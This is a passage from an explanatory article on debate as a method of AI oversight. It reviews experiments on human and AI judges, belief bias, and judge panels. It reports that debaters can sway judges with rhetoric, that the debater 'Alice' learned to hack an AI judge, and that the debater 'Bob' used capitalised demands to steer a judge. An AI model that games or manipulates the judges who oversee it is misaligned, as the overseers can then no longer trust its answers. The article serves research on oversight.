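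On average, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving a technique from one side to the other changed the probability of a given verdict by about 17 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

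These techniques probably work less well in an ordinary debate than the study's design suggests, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. But training applies a similar filter by reinforcing whatever wins, so the screened debates may be a reasonable guide to what a trained debater would learn to say.

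A more important limitation is that the researchers kept the opponent's speeches the same when they added a technique, so the opponent couldn't answer the new wording or point out a fallacy in it. In the diagram, this measures the direct path from a statement to the verdict and switches off the path through the opponent's reply. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to rhetoric, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good rebuttal.

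There is some evidence that exposing a technique would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have made them discount the argument, or people who already doubted an argument may have been more likely to notice its flaws.

Speaking order was associated with an even larger difference. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. In the 2025 experiments on debaters' beliefs, the AI judge instead favoured whoever spoke second, so a debater might have to learn a different strategy for each judge.

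### Human judges and false beliefs

The strongest evidence in favour of debate with human judges comes from a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants. It covered little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. The consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

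The researchers also tested AI judges on the same debates. These are the results for people and for three AI judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
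| Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

For people, the improvement after debate was statistically significant, while the small decline after consultancy was not. Final accuracy differed by about nine points, less than the difference in improvement, because the debate group began with more wrong answers. Debate also seemed to help with related questions the debaters had not discussed, but that gain could have been due to chance.

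Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma, a small open model, became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate had little to add for the more capable models because they already knew most of the facts. In earlier work, debaters often had information that the judge lacked. For example, Khan and colleagues hid the source text from the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which also used questions about a text, training the debaters improved the judges' verdicts.

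Some AI judges showed the belief bias that Irving and colleagues had worried about in people. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. It seemed to find support in each debate for whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a false belief, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the judges both to argue from the assigned belief and to abandon it if the debate gave them sufficient reason.

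### Errors that judges share

Several judges may be harder to mislead than one, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If the same argument misleads all seven, adding more judges like them doesn't help. The Google DeepMind researchers averaged eight verdicts from one model for every debate, which reduced random variation, but Alice still learned to hack the judge when there was no critic.

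Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues studied this problem theoretically in 2026, showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and arguing that juries with diverse members might reduce the risk. The experiments by Carro and colleagues give this idea some support. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy when all the judges used the same model. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of one model. The diverse judges differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

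For people, voting worked better than discussion. When participants' separate verdicts were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. A trained debater might still find a false argument that sways most people, and weighting by confidence would then be a poor safeguard, because the argument could also make them confident.

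### Better verdicts that debaters can still steer

The findings of the two human studies are compatible because a judge who is accurate after an ordinary debate can still be swayed by a debater that changes how it argues. Carro and colleagues measured people's accuracy after an ordinary debate, while the detective-story experiment measured how far a debater can sway them by changing its arguments.

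Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time against almost anything a dishonest debater might say, but one argument in a hundred is so misleading that the judge is right only 10% of the time after hearing it. An untrained debater that picks arguments at random will rarely use that one, so the judge's measured accuracy will be about 79%. A debater trained on the verdict has an incentive to find the misleading argument and use it every time. If the opponent can't learn to answer that argument, the same judge's accuracy falls to 10%.

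For this reason, results with untrained debaters can't show how a judge will fare with trained ones. Neither human study used debaters that had trained to win, and Carro and colleagues note that their results concern the average case, not the worst case. The detective-story researchers likewise told their debaters which techniques to use, and did not test whether debaters would discover them through training.

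The Google DeepMind experiment put a judge under this kind of pressure, and debate performed better than training without a critic. But the judge was an AI model and the questions had definite answers. The researchers warn that on matters of judgment, a plausible argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Even on mathematics, and despite the word limit, Bob kept trying to steer the judge. While Alice's answers were improving, Bob used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject them for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".
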